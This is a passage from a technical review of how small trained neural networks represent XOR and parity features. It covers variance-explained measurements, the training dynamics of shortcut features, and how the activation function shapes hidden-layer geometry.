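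In their survey of September 2026, Shi and colleagues similarly accept trained toy models as evidence about mechanisms, but only for the architecture and loss in question. They think the absolute-value and compressed-ReLU networks show that training can find shared circuits under particular objectives, but don't establish in general when it will. They note that Bhagat's curves come from single runs without reported seeds, and they treat the swapping test as support for the fourth-power code in the network tested. A similar result is less settled. *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* finds that a network that must report which of its inputs are active behaves like a Bloom filter, a data structure that records many items in shared bits, but the paper doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

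Shi and colleagues hold that a convincing case needs errors for each feature, interventions, and an account of what the weights do. The evidence for the XOR networks consists of attributions, which partly explain what the weights do, and losses that are not broken down by output. The missing measurements would take little work because these networks have at most 12 hidden neurons. One could hold a pair at (1,0), turn on the inputs of the other pairs one at a time, and record which outputs fall and which neurons cause the drop.

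## Training a simple feature and a parity feature side by side

Hamblin's XOR networks had only XORs as outputs, so they don't show how strong a trained XOR direction is compared with a basic feature in the same layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) made that comparison for parity in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a network to output one input bit and the parity of four other bits, then measured how much of the last hidden layer's variation each accounted for. The network learned both perfectly, but the single bit accounted for about ten times as much variation as the parity.

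### One network with two outputs

Each input is a list of random bits, 32 according to the main text and 64 according to the appendix. The easy feature is the value of one bit, A. The hard feature is (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2, which is 1 when an odd number of these four bits are on. The remaining bits are noise that the network has to learn to ignore. In the main runs, four input units carried copies of A, so that both features depended on four units. The results were similar with a single copy of A.

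The network has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 neurons. Their activation function is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Lampinen and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent on 4,096 examples and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

The two features are independent, each is true half the time, and each determines exactly one output. If the network represents one more strongly, the reason therefore can't be that more outputs depend on it.

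To measure strength, the paper uses the representation variance explained by a feature. A probe predicts a feature from the activations, whereas this measure predicts the activations from the feature. Let φ(I) be the layer's activations for input I, with the average over all inputs subtracted, and let f(I) be the feature's value, centred in the same way. Then

R² = 1 − E‖φ(I) − W·f(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²,

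where E is the average over inputs, ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over neurons, and W contains one regression weight per neuron. The denominator is the layer's total variance. A separate set of inputs supplies the regression weights, so a feature that the layer doesn't carry can score slightly below zero.

For a true-or-false feature, the best prediction is the average activation pattern for its current value. If the patterns for true and false are a distance α apart, and the feature is true with probability p, the formula becomes

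R² = p(1 − p)α² / total variance.

The distance α is the feature's salience. For two balanced features in the same layer, the ratio of their R² values is therefore the square of the ratio of their saliences.

### A tenfold difference in variance

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the single bit accounts for over 50% of the variance and the parity for around 5%. By the formula above, the parity's salience is at most about 32% of the bit's. Up to 45% of the variance belongs to neither feature. The two outputs can depend on at most two of the layer's 64 dimensions, so most of the dimensions don't affect the answers.

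The single bit had an advantage because a probe could read it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. During training, the network learned to output the bit almost immediately but took much longer to learn the parity.

The bit's variance kept growing long after the network had learned the bit, especially while accuracy on the parity was improving fastest. The paper's training curves show variance divided by the total at the end of training, so the rise is absolute growth, not just a change in share. Learning the parity therefore increased the bit's lead. Lampinen and colleagues suggest some cooperative pressure between the two features but don't identify a mechanism.

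In one run, the neurons that ended up carrying the most information about the parity were the ones that had initially carried the most about the bit, and their response to the bit grew as the network learned the parity. Many neurons also became more sensitive to other inputs. This is what one would expect if gradient descent enlarged a neuron's weights to strengthen its parity signal and thereby amplified everything else the neuron carried.

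Parity also relied on fewer neurons. Probe weights were spread less evenly across the layer for harder features than for easier ones, even when the network learned the harder feature first.

The single bit determined the first two principal components, and the parity appeared in the third. Each additional single-bit output moved the parity one component later, so with four single-bit outputs it appeared in the sixth. Marks's XOR in LLaMA-2-13B also became visible only from the sixth component onwards. In the toy network, training had directly rewarded the feature that appeared in that position.

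### Learning order and prevalence

Learning order explains part of the difference. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the bit first and added the parity later, the result was almost the same as with simultaneous training, as expected, since the network learns the bit first anyway. Training on the parity first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The parity explained more variance than the bit at the end of that first phase, but the bit quickly overtook it once the network had to output both.

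Parity also seems to form along a less direct path. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026), networks learned the parity of the signs of k Gaussian inputs. As k increased, their representations took a more roundabout path during training, whether compared at equal accuracy or after equal training time. The same happened when networks learned the parity of animal-versus-vehicle labels across several photographs. An index of how winding the path was rose from 1.54 to 4.41 and then to 8.13 as the parity combined more labels, and it increased in all five sets of runs. The index helps explain why networks learn parity late, but not why parity is faint, because it doesn't measure the parity's final strength.

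To test the effect of prevalence, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output two single bits and two parities. One feature of each kind was true in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. The rarer features explained less variance, although the networks again learned all four. They attribute this to learning order, because frequent features effectively receive more gradient updates, so the networks learn them earlier.

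Part of the effect, however, follows from the definition of R², which includes the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 for a feature that is true half the time and 0.09 for one that is true 10% of the time, so the rarer feature would explain only 36% as much variance at the same salience. Only a larger drop would show that the activations moved less. The correction matters more in sparse toy models, because a feature with p = 1% explains only 4% as much variance as a balanced feature with the same salience. Comparisons between sparse features should use the distance α, or at least divide R² by p(1 − p).

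### Did any variant test pairs?

A network can compute the parity of four bits by combining two pairwise XORs, as (W XOR X) XOR (Y XOR Z), or by counting the active bits without representing the XOR of either pair. The main result therefore provides little evidence about whether networks represent pairwise XORs.

Other runs did include them. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the four-bit parity with other nonlinear features and trained each one alongside a single bit:

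- W AND X AND Y AND Z
- (W OR X) XOR (Y OR Z)
- (W AND X) XOR (Y AND Z)
- W XOR X
- (W XOR X) AND (Y XOR Z)

When networks trained on both features at once, the gap between easy and hard features remained large across this set. The four-way AND is a special case because a linear rule can compute it by checking whether the bits sum to more than 3.5. It was also true in half the examples, so it is a poor guide to the ANDs in Newgas's networks, which are rarely true.

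In another experiment, each network had four outputs drawn at random from five types of feature, ranging from single bits to four-bit parity. Each feature's share of the variance depended on its difficulty. Adding single-bit outputs reduced the shares of all more complex features, while adding hard outputs increased the shares of simpler ones. Adding pairwise XOR outputs increased the shares of simpler features and reduced those of features at least as complex as XOR. But the training sets were small, and the networks generalised four-bit parity reliably only when all the other outputs were single bits. With other combinations of outputs, a low share for parity may therefore mean that the network had not properly learned it.

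The paper's transformer experiments also include a pairwise XOR. The networks took strings of letters as input and output eight features of them, including whether all but one of a group of letters matched a target. For a group of two letters, that is the XOR of the two matches. Just before the output, simpler features again explained more variance than complex ones, and features output earlier in the sequence explained more than later ones. But the transformer produced each answer at a different position, so the features weren't competing for the same activations, unlike in the small feedforward network.

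A related result came from image networks that had to classify one object and report whether two others had the same colour, texture or shape. Like XOR, a match depends on the relation between two properties. At the layer that pools information across the image, the single object's properties generally explained more variance than the matches did, but most of this difference had disappeared by the last hidden layer.

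### Looking for the parts of an XOR

A small share for XOR could also mean that the layer strongly represents the parts from which the output computes the XOR, such as an AND and an OR, and only weakly represents the XOR itself.

*Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”*, the appendix to an earlier study of easy and hard features, shows how different the two kinds of two-neuron circuit discussed with Hamblin's networks can be. One has an AND neuron and an OR neuron, and the other has neurons for "a but not b" and "b but not a". The distances between activations for every pair of inputs in one circuit have a correlation of −0.8 with the corresponding distances in the other.

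The shares for such circuits follow from the definition of R². The table assumes balanced, independent inputs and hand-set weights of 1 or −1, with s = W + X + Y + Z. A linear output can compute the target exactly from each layer.

| Hidden layer | Target | Variance explained by the target | By the individual input bits | By other combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a but not b", "b but not a" | a XOR b | 33% | 67% | none |
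| AND, OR | a XOR b | 33% | 67% | none |
| ReLU(a + b), ReLU(a + b − 1) | a XOR b | 9% | 91% | none |
| ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1), ReLU(s − 2), ReLU(s − 3) | parity of four bits | 1% | 91% | 8% |

The layer in the last row counts active bits, and the output recovers the parity as

s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3).

Lampinen and colleagues also describe summing the bits first as the natural way to compute parity. So a layer used only to provide parity may have just 1% of its variance along the parity. That share can be larger in a deeper network, because an earlier layer can count the bits and the last layer can then represent mainly the result.

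To include the parts in their measurement, they gave each of the 16 possible combinations of W, X, Y and Z its own label and predicted the activations from all 16 labels at once. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these labels, so the resulting R² covers the individual bits, their ANDs and ORs, the count, every pairwise XOR and the parity. For balanced, independent bits, R² is the sum of 15 separate shares: four for single bits, six for pairwise XORs, four for three-way parities and one for the four-way parity. It doesn't cover combinations with other inputs, such as W AND A.

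Even by this broader measure, the hard inputs remained far behind the single bit when the network learned both features together. The gap disappeared only when the network had learned the hard feature first and the measurement included all the input patterns. In some of those cases, the hard inputs were slightly ahead.

Both changes are necessary because they remove different causes of the difference between the two features. Training on the parity first keeps the network from learning the single bit earlier, but the variance devoted to computing the parity is still spread over many patterns, and measuring the parity alone misses most of it. Counting all the patterns recovers that variance, but if the features are trained together, the single bit has already had time to become dominant. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) conclude that learning order and the variety of ways to represent a nonlinear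 feature together explain most of the difference. A linear feature doesn't have this variety, because its natural representations are all equivalent up to a linear transformation.

The broad measure counts every response to the four bits, including responses that do not help compute the parity. Before training, the patterns together already explained more variance than the single bit, so some of what the measure finds in a trained network may be left over from its random starting weights. The total also does not show whether W XOR X is among the components. Separate regressions for the 15 components would show this, and whether a network trained on the four-way parity builds it from pairwise XORs.

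### Architecture, optimiser and dropout

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the comparison between the single bit and four-bit parity with other settings:

| Change | Effect on the single bit's lead |
|---|---|
| More hidden layers | larger |
| Wider hidden layers | little change |
| Skip connections | similar |
| tanh instead of leaky ReLU | slightly smaller |
| Smaller initial weights | somewhat larger |
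| Other optimisers, without dropout | similar |
| Dropout with plain gradient descent or AdaGrad | remains, and is smallest at moderate dropout |
| Dropout with Adam and most other optimisers | disappears or reverses at moderate or high dropout |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The reversal appeared only once training had converged. Earlier, when accuracy on the parity was already 90 to 95%, the single bit still dominated with every optimiser. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. Dropout could plausibly favour the parity because a weak signal confined to a few neurons is easily lost when neurons are switched off, but this doesn't explain why the choice of optimiser matters.

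The effect shows that a network that computes a parity need not represent it faintly. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) state that the differences generally persist across optimisers and with regularisation such as dropout. This holds for the transformers in the 2024 paper, where the order of the features remained fairly stable under dropout, but not for small feedforward networks trained with Adam.

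The feature a network learns first is often, but not always, the one it represents most strongly. In image experiments, convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour most strongly, and colour was also the easiest property to learn. ResNets, which have skip connections, were another exception because they also learned colour first but represented shape most strongly. When the task changed to images with several objects and binary labels, the ResNets also represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

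### Changing the activations along the parity direction

R² is correlational, so it can't show that the network uses the variance it measures. Lampinen and colleagues therefore intervened on one of the trained networks. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted when the feature is true and when it is false, then shifted the activations for every test input by positive or negative multiples of this difference.

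A large enough change along the single bit's direction flipped the network's prediction of the bit for every input and left all its predictions of the parity unchanged. A change along the parity's direction flipped only the parity predictions, unless the change was extremely large, so this direction is dedicated to the parity.

Some of this follows from measuring in the last hidden layer, which must contain a direction for every answer the network gets right. And if the answer about A doesn't depend on the parity, moving the activations from their even-parity average to their odd-parity average should barely affect it. A similar test in an earlier layer would have been more informative.

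Much smaller changes were enough to flip the parity answers than the bit answers. The activations for the two parity values are closer together, but the output is more sensitive along that direction, so a weak direction can determine an output as completely as a strong one. The paper suggests that small disturbances to the activations might also affect the parity more than the bit.

Interventions can miss faint features. Researchers usually find a direction with regression, clustering or principal components before they intervene on it, so they don't test weak directions that these methods overlook. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add that a strong change along one direction can override other contributions to the same output, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that the direction is the only cause.

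### What variance-based methods miss

Researchers often keep only the first few principal components to simplify a network or plot its activations. In one trained network, the first two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the single bit, but accuracy on the parity stayed at chance until Lampinen and colleagues kept at least four. Removing the largest components reduced accuracy on the bit first. Someone who plotted only the first two components would see two clean clusters and might conclude that the network had learned only the single bit.

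Comparisons between networks have a similar problem. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a network's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates these distances across networks. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) applied it to networks with 32 binary inputs. A network trained to output both a linear feature and an XOR had activations that closely resembled those of a network trained only on the linear feature. Networks that relied on the XOR resembled each other much less than networks that relied on the linear feature did. This may be because two networks can compute the same XOR with different intermediate steps, as in the pair of XOR circuits with a correlation of −0.8.

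In the 2024 experiments, two networks that had both learned four-bit parities appeared less similar to each other than either did to a network that had learned only single bits. Replacing the distance measure with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the activations, gave qualitatively similar results.

Feature strength also affects what a probe learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained probes on the activations to predict a label that agreed with the single bit and with the parity equally often, then tested them on data where only one of the two features predicted the label. When the label agreed only loosely with the features, the probes relied on both about equally. As the agreement became stronger, they relied increasingly on the single bit. This makes sense because two unreliable predictors together are more accurate than one, but when either feature alone is enough, a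 probe can use the stronger one with smaller weights. Probes with hidden layers behaved much like linear ones.

Marks's worry about probes trained with b always false concerned the same kind of choice, between a and a XOR b. If the XOR has a tenth of a's variance, the same ratio as between the parity and the single bit, the algebra from Shah's reply implies that the probe keeps 82% of its original margin when b becomes true. The classifiers' preference for the single bit is therefore experimental evidence that a difference in salience can keep probes on the basic feature, though the evidence is indirect because the parity was unrelated to the bit.

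### Can salience show that an XOR is incidental?

In these networks, simple features were usually stronger than derived ones, even when training rewarded both. This agrees with Shah's proposal that basic features are more salient than their XORs. But it also means that a faint XOR is poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

The parity that the network had to output had at most about 32% of the single bit's salience. In the idealised version of Newgas's circuit, an XOR that no output needed had about 28 to 35% of a basic feature's salience. The tasks, widths and measurements differ, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, no threshold on salience alone would have classified the parity direction as dedicated and the XOR direction as incidental.

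The experiment also complicates the utility explanation, in which training gives more resources to features that lower the loss more. Each feature was necessary for exactly one output, and both losses approached zero. The features were therefore equally useful at the end of training, but their variance differed tenfold. A weaker version of the explanation could still hold, in which a feature's strength reflects how early and easily it lowered the loss. Shah suggested, in reply to the tagging hypothesis, that a network's only record of which features are basic might be their strength. If so, that record would rank two equally useful features very differently.

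Two differences from Marks's experiment limit the comparison. Marks compared an XOR with its own components, whereas the main shares reported here compare the parity of W, X, Y and Z with A, which is not an input to that parity. Training also rewarded every feature whose share the paper reports separately, so there is no measured share for an unrewarded XOR in the same layer.

The network's two outputs, A and parity, are a pair of Boolean features, and neither output requires their XOR. We could therefore compare the parity the network is trained to output with an XOR that might form incidentally under the same training conditions. This would involve measuring how much variance A XOR parity explains in the last hidden layer and changing the activations along that direction. If A XOR parity were readable and explained close to 5% of the variance, only the intervention would distinguish it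 from the trained parity.

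## Training on an XOR label that a simpler feature also predicts

The single bit and the parity in Lampinen's networks were independent, and each had its own output. XOR is harder to learn when it is the only output and another input usually matches it. The network can then get most answers right from that input alone, so training may produce no XOR direction.

### Finding XOR without a shortcut

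Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed training when no single input predicts the label. Each example has d inputs, each independently +1 (true) or −1 (false) with equal probability. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they are equal. The other inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, trains both layers at once from small random weights. Every batch is new, so the network can't memorise examples.

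No single input correlates with the label, so training at first depends on the small x₁x₂ term in each random neuron. This term is proportional to w₁w₂, the product of the neuron's weights on the two inputs. If the neuron's output weight is positive, a more negative w₁w₂ lowers the loss, so gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to −w₂ and w₂ in proportion to −w₁. The difference w₁ − w₂ then grows exponentially while the sum w₁ + w₂ shrinks. In neurons with a negative output weight, the sum grows and the difference shrinks.

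In the signal-finding phase, the useful part of a neuron's weights starts at about 1/√d of their total length and grows by a factor of about √d, which takes time proportional to log d. The network's output is still close to zero, so the neurons barely affect each other. By the end, for each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂, at least a tenth of the neurons respond strongly to it.

The tuning happens in a shorter signal-heavy phase. The combination that the network classifies worst produces the largest gradient, so the neurons for that combination grow fastest until the four groups are balanced. A neuron's input and output weights also increase each other's growth, and the neurons that have learned the XOR outgrow the rest even if they are a minority.

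LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give the smallest ideal network of this kind:

output = ½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)].

Each neuron is active for only one combination of inputs. The first two form the two-neuron difference circuit and bring the output to +1 when the inputs differ. The other two bring it to −1 when the inputs are equal. Without them, the network would need a bias to do this. As in the two-neuron circuit, the XOR is as salient as each input.

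Glasgow proves that the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than d. Methods that keep the hidden neurons close to their random starting weights need about d². Training the hidden layer therefore greatly reduces the number of examples needed when the XOR could be of any one of many pairs.

### Adding the shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar kept this task but let a third input, the shortcut x₃, equal the label with probability 1 − λ. A small λ means x₃ correlates strongly with the label, and λ = 1/2 gives Glasgow's data again. The inputs x₁ and x₂ remain independent and balanced, and x₃ correlates with their XOR but not with either input alone.

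Each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ makes up 25% of the examples. When λ = 0.1, that 25% splits into 22.5% where x₃ agrees with the label and 2.5% where it disagrees. The rule "answer x₃" is therefore right on 4 × 22.5% = 90% of all examples. If x₃ becomes random, the rule's accuracy drops to 50%.

The shortcut also raises the accuracy an XOR probe must beat. On this data, a linear rule can reach 92.5% by answering "true" whenever x₃ + 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.5 is positive. This rule follows the shortcut except when x₁ and x₂ are both false, where it always answers "false". A probe of a layer that carries only the three inputs could do the same, so a score of 92% would not be evidence of an XOR direction. Testing on data in which x₃ is independent of the label lowers the limit for a linear rule back to 75%.

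The main theorem covers very strong correlations, where λ shrinks faster than 1/log d and examples in which x₃ disagrees with the label become vanishingly rare. In this case, the network almost always follows the shortcut after about as much training as XOR alone would need. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where x₃ agrees with the label and 0% on those where it disagrees. The theorem also assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate, large batches of new examples and a wide enough hidden layer.

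The simulations are much smaller than these assumptions allow. A typical run has 100 inputs, 10 neurons, λ = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000. At d = 100, 1/log d is about 0.22, which is not much larger than λ, and the theorem requires a width well above log⁵d, which is about 2,000. The simulated network still goes through the predicted phases, as do versions with 1,000 inputs. The paper gives no error bars because it uses the simulations only to illustrate the theory.

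### Why the shortcut comes first

The shortcut x₃ correlates with the label, so from the first step training pushes a neuron with a positive output weight towards x₃ in proportion to 1/2 − λ (0.4 at λ = 0.1), whatever the neuron's current weights are. The push that makes w₁ and w₂ differ is proportional to those weights, which are tiny at the start. With 100 inputs, this second push is initially about ten times weaker than the first, and the ratio between them grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs.

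Training begins with a very short phase in which every neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. If a neuron starts with the wrong sign, its weight on x₃ shrinks to zero and then grows with the opposite sign. In the second phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially, and by the end of it the network's answer is x₃ on almost all inputs.

The XOR weights also grow exponentially during this time. They are behind because the shortcut gets a larger initial push, and so far nothing suppresses them. This part of the analysis holds for any fixed λ below 1/2, so in LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting the network learns the shortcut first even when the correlation is moderate.

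Suppression begins in the third and longest phase. With logistic loss, an example's gradient shrinks as the network classifies it correctly with more confidence. As the shortcut gets stronger, the examples where it agrees with the label come to produce almost no gradient. The examples where it disagrees still produce large gradients, but under the theorem's assumptions there are too few of them to affect training much. The XOR part of each neuron then grows by no more than a factor polynomial in log d over the rest of the period.

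### What happens to incidental XORs

The neurons' formula shows how a dominant shortcut affects other XORs in the layer. The calculation below is not in the paper, whose simulations track weights and margins rather than probe scores.

Suppose a neuron's weight on x₃ is positive and larger than everything else in its sum. The neuron is then on exactly when x₃ is true, and its output is

½(1 + x₃)(w₃ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

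Multiplying this out gives no x₁x₂ term. Before training, the neuron had a faint, incidental XOR of x₁ and x₂, but even that has disappeared because these inputs no longer affect whether the neuron is on.

The output contains x₁x₃, with the same coefficient as x₁. The corresponding neurons for x₃ = −1 have the same structure, but with the sign of x₁x₃ reversed. In a layer with both kinds of neuron, a probe can therefore read x₁ XOR x₃ as easily as x₁, though how easily depends on the width. The same is true for every other input paired with the shortcut.

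Training on a correlated label could thus leave the layer without the XOR that the label is based on, but with many XORs that aren't needed for any output. This resembles Greenblatt's prediction that a network combines its most salient features with many others. The possibility would be easy to test by probing the simulated networks for x₁ XOR x₂ and x₁ XOR x₃, although the layer would need many more neurons than the ten in the smaller runs.

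### When the XOR catches up

If λ stays fixed, the examples where the simpler feature disagrees with the XOR label continue to influence training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates how much gradient towards the correct feature remains once part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible.

At 90% agreement, the best use of the shortcut is to give its answer with 90% confidence. The agreeing examples make up 90% of the data and each have a gradient weight of 0.1, while the other 10% each have a weight of 0.9, so each group contributes 0.09. These contributions cancel in the gradient towards the shortcut but add up to 0.18 in the gradient towards the XOR. Without a shortcut, the total would be 0.5, so the gradient towards the XOR is 36% of its normal size. For an agreement rate of λ, the factor is 4λ(1 − λ).

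LaBonte and Muthukumar find a related result in a simplified model of a single neuron. The neuron's shortcut weight settles at a fixed strength, while its XOR weight keeps growing exponentially and eventually becomes larger. The table uses their formula with the learning rate of the small simulations and an initial XOR weight of 0.001, the typical size in a network with 100 inputs. The count starts when the shortcut weight reaches its fixed strength.

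| Shortcut agrees with label | Loss removed by the shortcut alone | Gradient towards XOR, relative to no shortcut | Steps until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 64% | 320 |
| 90% | 53% | 36% | 370 |
| 99% | 92% | 4% | 1,700 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.4% | 11,400 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the single-neuron model ties the output weight to the shortcut weight and so wrongly predicts slower XOR learning when the correlation is very weak. For strong correlations, though, the model suggests that the XOR is delayed rather than permanently lost. The theorem does not contradict this, because it covers training only up to about the time the network would take to learn XOR in isolation.

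In the simulations, the networks also learn the XOR, though later than the shortcut, when λ is large enough. The shortcut weights rise, overshoot and fall, and around step 500 several neurons start to learn the XOR. The networks with the larger values of λ eventually classify both agreeing and disagreeing examples perfectly. Their neurons split into two groups, one with large weights for the XOR and small ones for the shortcut, and the other with the reverse. The XOR group is larger when the correlation is weaker, but the shortcut never disappears completely.

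### Parities of different complexity

Qiu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in networks of 100 neurons. Their label was one function of the inputs, and a simpler function of separate inputs, the shortcut, matched the label with a set probability. In the main parity runs, the label was the parity of ten inputs and the shortcut was the parity of four others. The comparison with two-input XOR is therefore indirect, and the shortcut was itself computed from several inputs.

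They measured what the network's answers correlated with on balanced data, where the shortcut and the label are independent. They also retrained the output layer on balanced data to predict either parity. The retrained layer is a linear probe of the hidden layer, so its "decoded correlation" measures how well a parity can be read linearly. A correlation of 0.95 means 97.5% accuracy.

The networks took longer to learn the ten-input parity when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the label delayed learning considerably. The number of passes needed to learn the parity changed little until the shortcut agreed with the label about 80% of the time, then rose steeply. Even at 99% agreement, the networks eventually learned the correct parity perfectly if they received new examples throughout training. With a fixed set of 20,000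 examples, many runs ended with a low correlation.

The factor 4λ(1 − λ) explains the threshold better than the proposal that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the correct parity's only when the correlation is strong enough. If learning time is inversely proportional to this factor, learning slows by a factor of 1.6 at 80% agreement, 2.8 at 90% and 25 at 99%, which would look like a threshold on a graph. The paper's formula makes the initial-gradient explanation unlikely. For 21 inputs, it gives a four-input shortcut with 90% agreement an initial gradient about 16 times that of the ten-input parity, and the two gradients would be equal at only 52% agreement.

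### Readable before the output relies on it

Retraining the output layer improved accuracy on the correct parity most early in learning. At that point, the hidden layer already contained more information about the parity than the network's answers showed, because the original output layer still gave too much weight to the shortcut.

The improvement came from reducing the output weights of neurons that responded to the shortcut's inputs relative to those that responded to the correct parity's. In the parity task, the mean output weight was 1.53 for the correct parity's neurons and 0.97 for the shortcut's. Retraining on balanced data reduced these means to 0.57 and 0.01, raising their ratio from 1.6 to 57. Retraining on the original, correlated data raised the ratio only to 3.6.

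The parity direction in this case is neither clearly dedicated nor clearly incidental. Training produced the neurons for the correct parity because they lower the loss, and the output already used them to some extent. Changing the activations along the parity direction at several points in training would show how much the answers depend on it.

As in the XOR simulations, separate neurons carried the two features. The neurons that later learned the correct parity were those that had not learned the shortcut during its rapid early growth. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to ReLU's on-off behaviour. When the shortcut's inputs alone determine whether a neuron is on, and the rest of the network already responds uniformly to the correct parity, the gradient on that neuron's other weights is zero. They suggest that in a small network, shortcut neurons could occupy so much of the layer that the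 network never learns the correct parity. Width would then matter for a different reason than in the earlier experiments, where narrow layers had to share neurons between several XORs.

The shortcut often remained readable after the network had learned the correct parity. At about 60% agreement, it faded as training continued, but at high agreement it persisted, even with regularisation. The paper attributes this to training ending before the network is completely confident, and states that the shortcut's best strength would otherwise fall to zero. However, minimising the paper's loss formula gives a nonzero limit. As confidence in the correct parity grows without bound, the shortcut's best contribution to the output falls from 2.2 to 1.1 at 90% agreement, and from 0.4 to 0.2 at 60%. It becomes negligible only relative to the parity's own contribution. At 60% agreement, there is much less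 of the shortcut to retain.

A correlated shortcut does not always produce a distinct phase in which the network has learned only the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues tested "staircase" functions, which take the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Networks learn these one term at a time, because each term builds on the one before. When both the label and the shortcut were staircases, the networks learned parts of both at the same time.

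### Which directions small neurons follow

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, provide a way to compare candidate directions without running the training. They study networks that start with extremely small weights. For a weight vector v of length 1, define

G(v) = average of y·ReLU(v·x),

which measures how well a neuron with those weights agrees with the label. (Their version has a constant factor and slightly smooths the ReLU.) They prove that the neurons that matter early on are those aligned with the directions where G is furthest from zero. The rest remain negligible. The number of these directions depends on the data but not on the width of the layer, so a wide network initially behaves like a small one.

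The XOR-like data consist of clusters of points around four directions at right angles, with opposite clusters sharing a label. This is the XOR square rotated by 45 degrees. The data are symmetric, so no single input predicts the label. They identify the learned features and find that the network relies more on a few directions late in training. The result for this final stage depends on an assumption about how a four-neuron network converges, which they check experimentally. They also suggest that features from the middle of training may be more useful for new tasks than those from the end, and experiments with combined pairs of images support this.

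Applying G to LaBonte and Muthukumar's data gives a prediction that neither paper makes. A neuron that reads only x₃ has G = 1/2 − λ. The best neuron for one of the XOR combinations may also put some weight on x₃, and for λ up to 1/4 it has

G = √(1/8 + (1/4 − λ)²).

At 90% agreement, the shortcut scores 0.400 and the XOR neuron 0.384. At 80%, they score 0.300 and 0.357. The scores are equal at 87.5%. Below that, a network with small enough initial weights and enough neurons should therefore learn the XOR first, and below 75% the best XOR neurons should ignore the shortcut.

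This seems to conflict with the finding that the shortcut comes first at every fixed λ below 1/2, but the two results take different limits. LaBonte and Muthukumar let the number of inputs grow, so random neurons start almost perpendicular to the XOR directions, and the steady push from x₃ turns them towards x₃ first. Tsoy and Konstantinov hold the data fixed and shrink the initial weights towards zero. Any neuron that starts near a better direction then has time to outgrow the others, but with many inputs a network may need an enormous number of neurons to include one. Training networks with few inputs at 80% agreement, with different widths and initial weights, would show where the order changes.

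### Correlation with the label and correlation between the inputs

The shortcut experiments all vary how often another feature agrees with the label, but not how often the XOR's own inputs agree with each other. x₁ and x₂ are independent in Glasgow's data and in LaBonte and Muthukumar's, as are the inputs to the correct parity in Qiu and colleagues' data. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's data, the symmetry of the clusters makes the two XOR inputs uncorrelated.

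Correlated inputs would make the labels unbalanced. If x₁ and x₂ were equal in 90% of examples, always answering "false" would be right 90% of the time. Once the network had learned to give that answer with 90% confidence, the rare examples with different inputs and the common ones with equal inputs would contribute equally to the gradient towards the XOR, which would again be 36% of its normal size. A delay is therefore plausible here too, but it would come from the constant answer, and neurons would have no competing feature to take up.

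None of these four papers tests that prediction. Hamblin and colleagues used strongly correlated inputs in their XOR networks, but they kept the correlation at one strength and did not compare the results with independent inputs. A direct test would train the same network at several levels of correlation between x₁ and x₂, with every other input independent of the label, and measure on balanced data when the XOR becomes readable.

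## How the activation function changes what the hidden layer keeps

Nearly all the networks so far used ReLU or a close variant. An older alternative, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends, whereas ReLU is flat only below zero. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer of either tanh or ReLU units, and varied how closely the arrangement of the inputs resembled that of the labels. The tanh layers came to reflect mainly the structure of the labels, while the ReLU layers kept more of the structure of the inputs.

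### Four clusters and one label

In the simplest task, the inputs form four clusters. Alleman and colleagues drew the centres x₁ to x₄ from a normal distribution and added noise with a variance of 1 to each sample. The network had to separate clusters 1 and 2 from clusters 3 and 4. The researchers trained only the weights into the hidden layer and fixed the output weights at +1 or −1, but found essentially the same behaviour when they trained the output weights too. Each result covers 20 networks.

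Two Boolean features describe the clusters. Let a be the label, true for clusters 1 and 2, and let b be true for clusters 1 and 3. Their XOR is true for clusters 2 and 3. The network can predict the label without using b or the XOR. But random cluster centres in a high-dimensional space are about equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron, so a linear probe can read a, b and the XOR from the raw input. The input therefore already has an XOR direction, which the hidden layer can only keep or lose.

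The paper uses four measures:

- **Linear decodability** is a linear classifier's accuracy on the trained label and on other ways of dividing the clusters.
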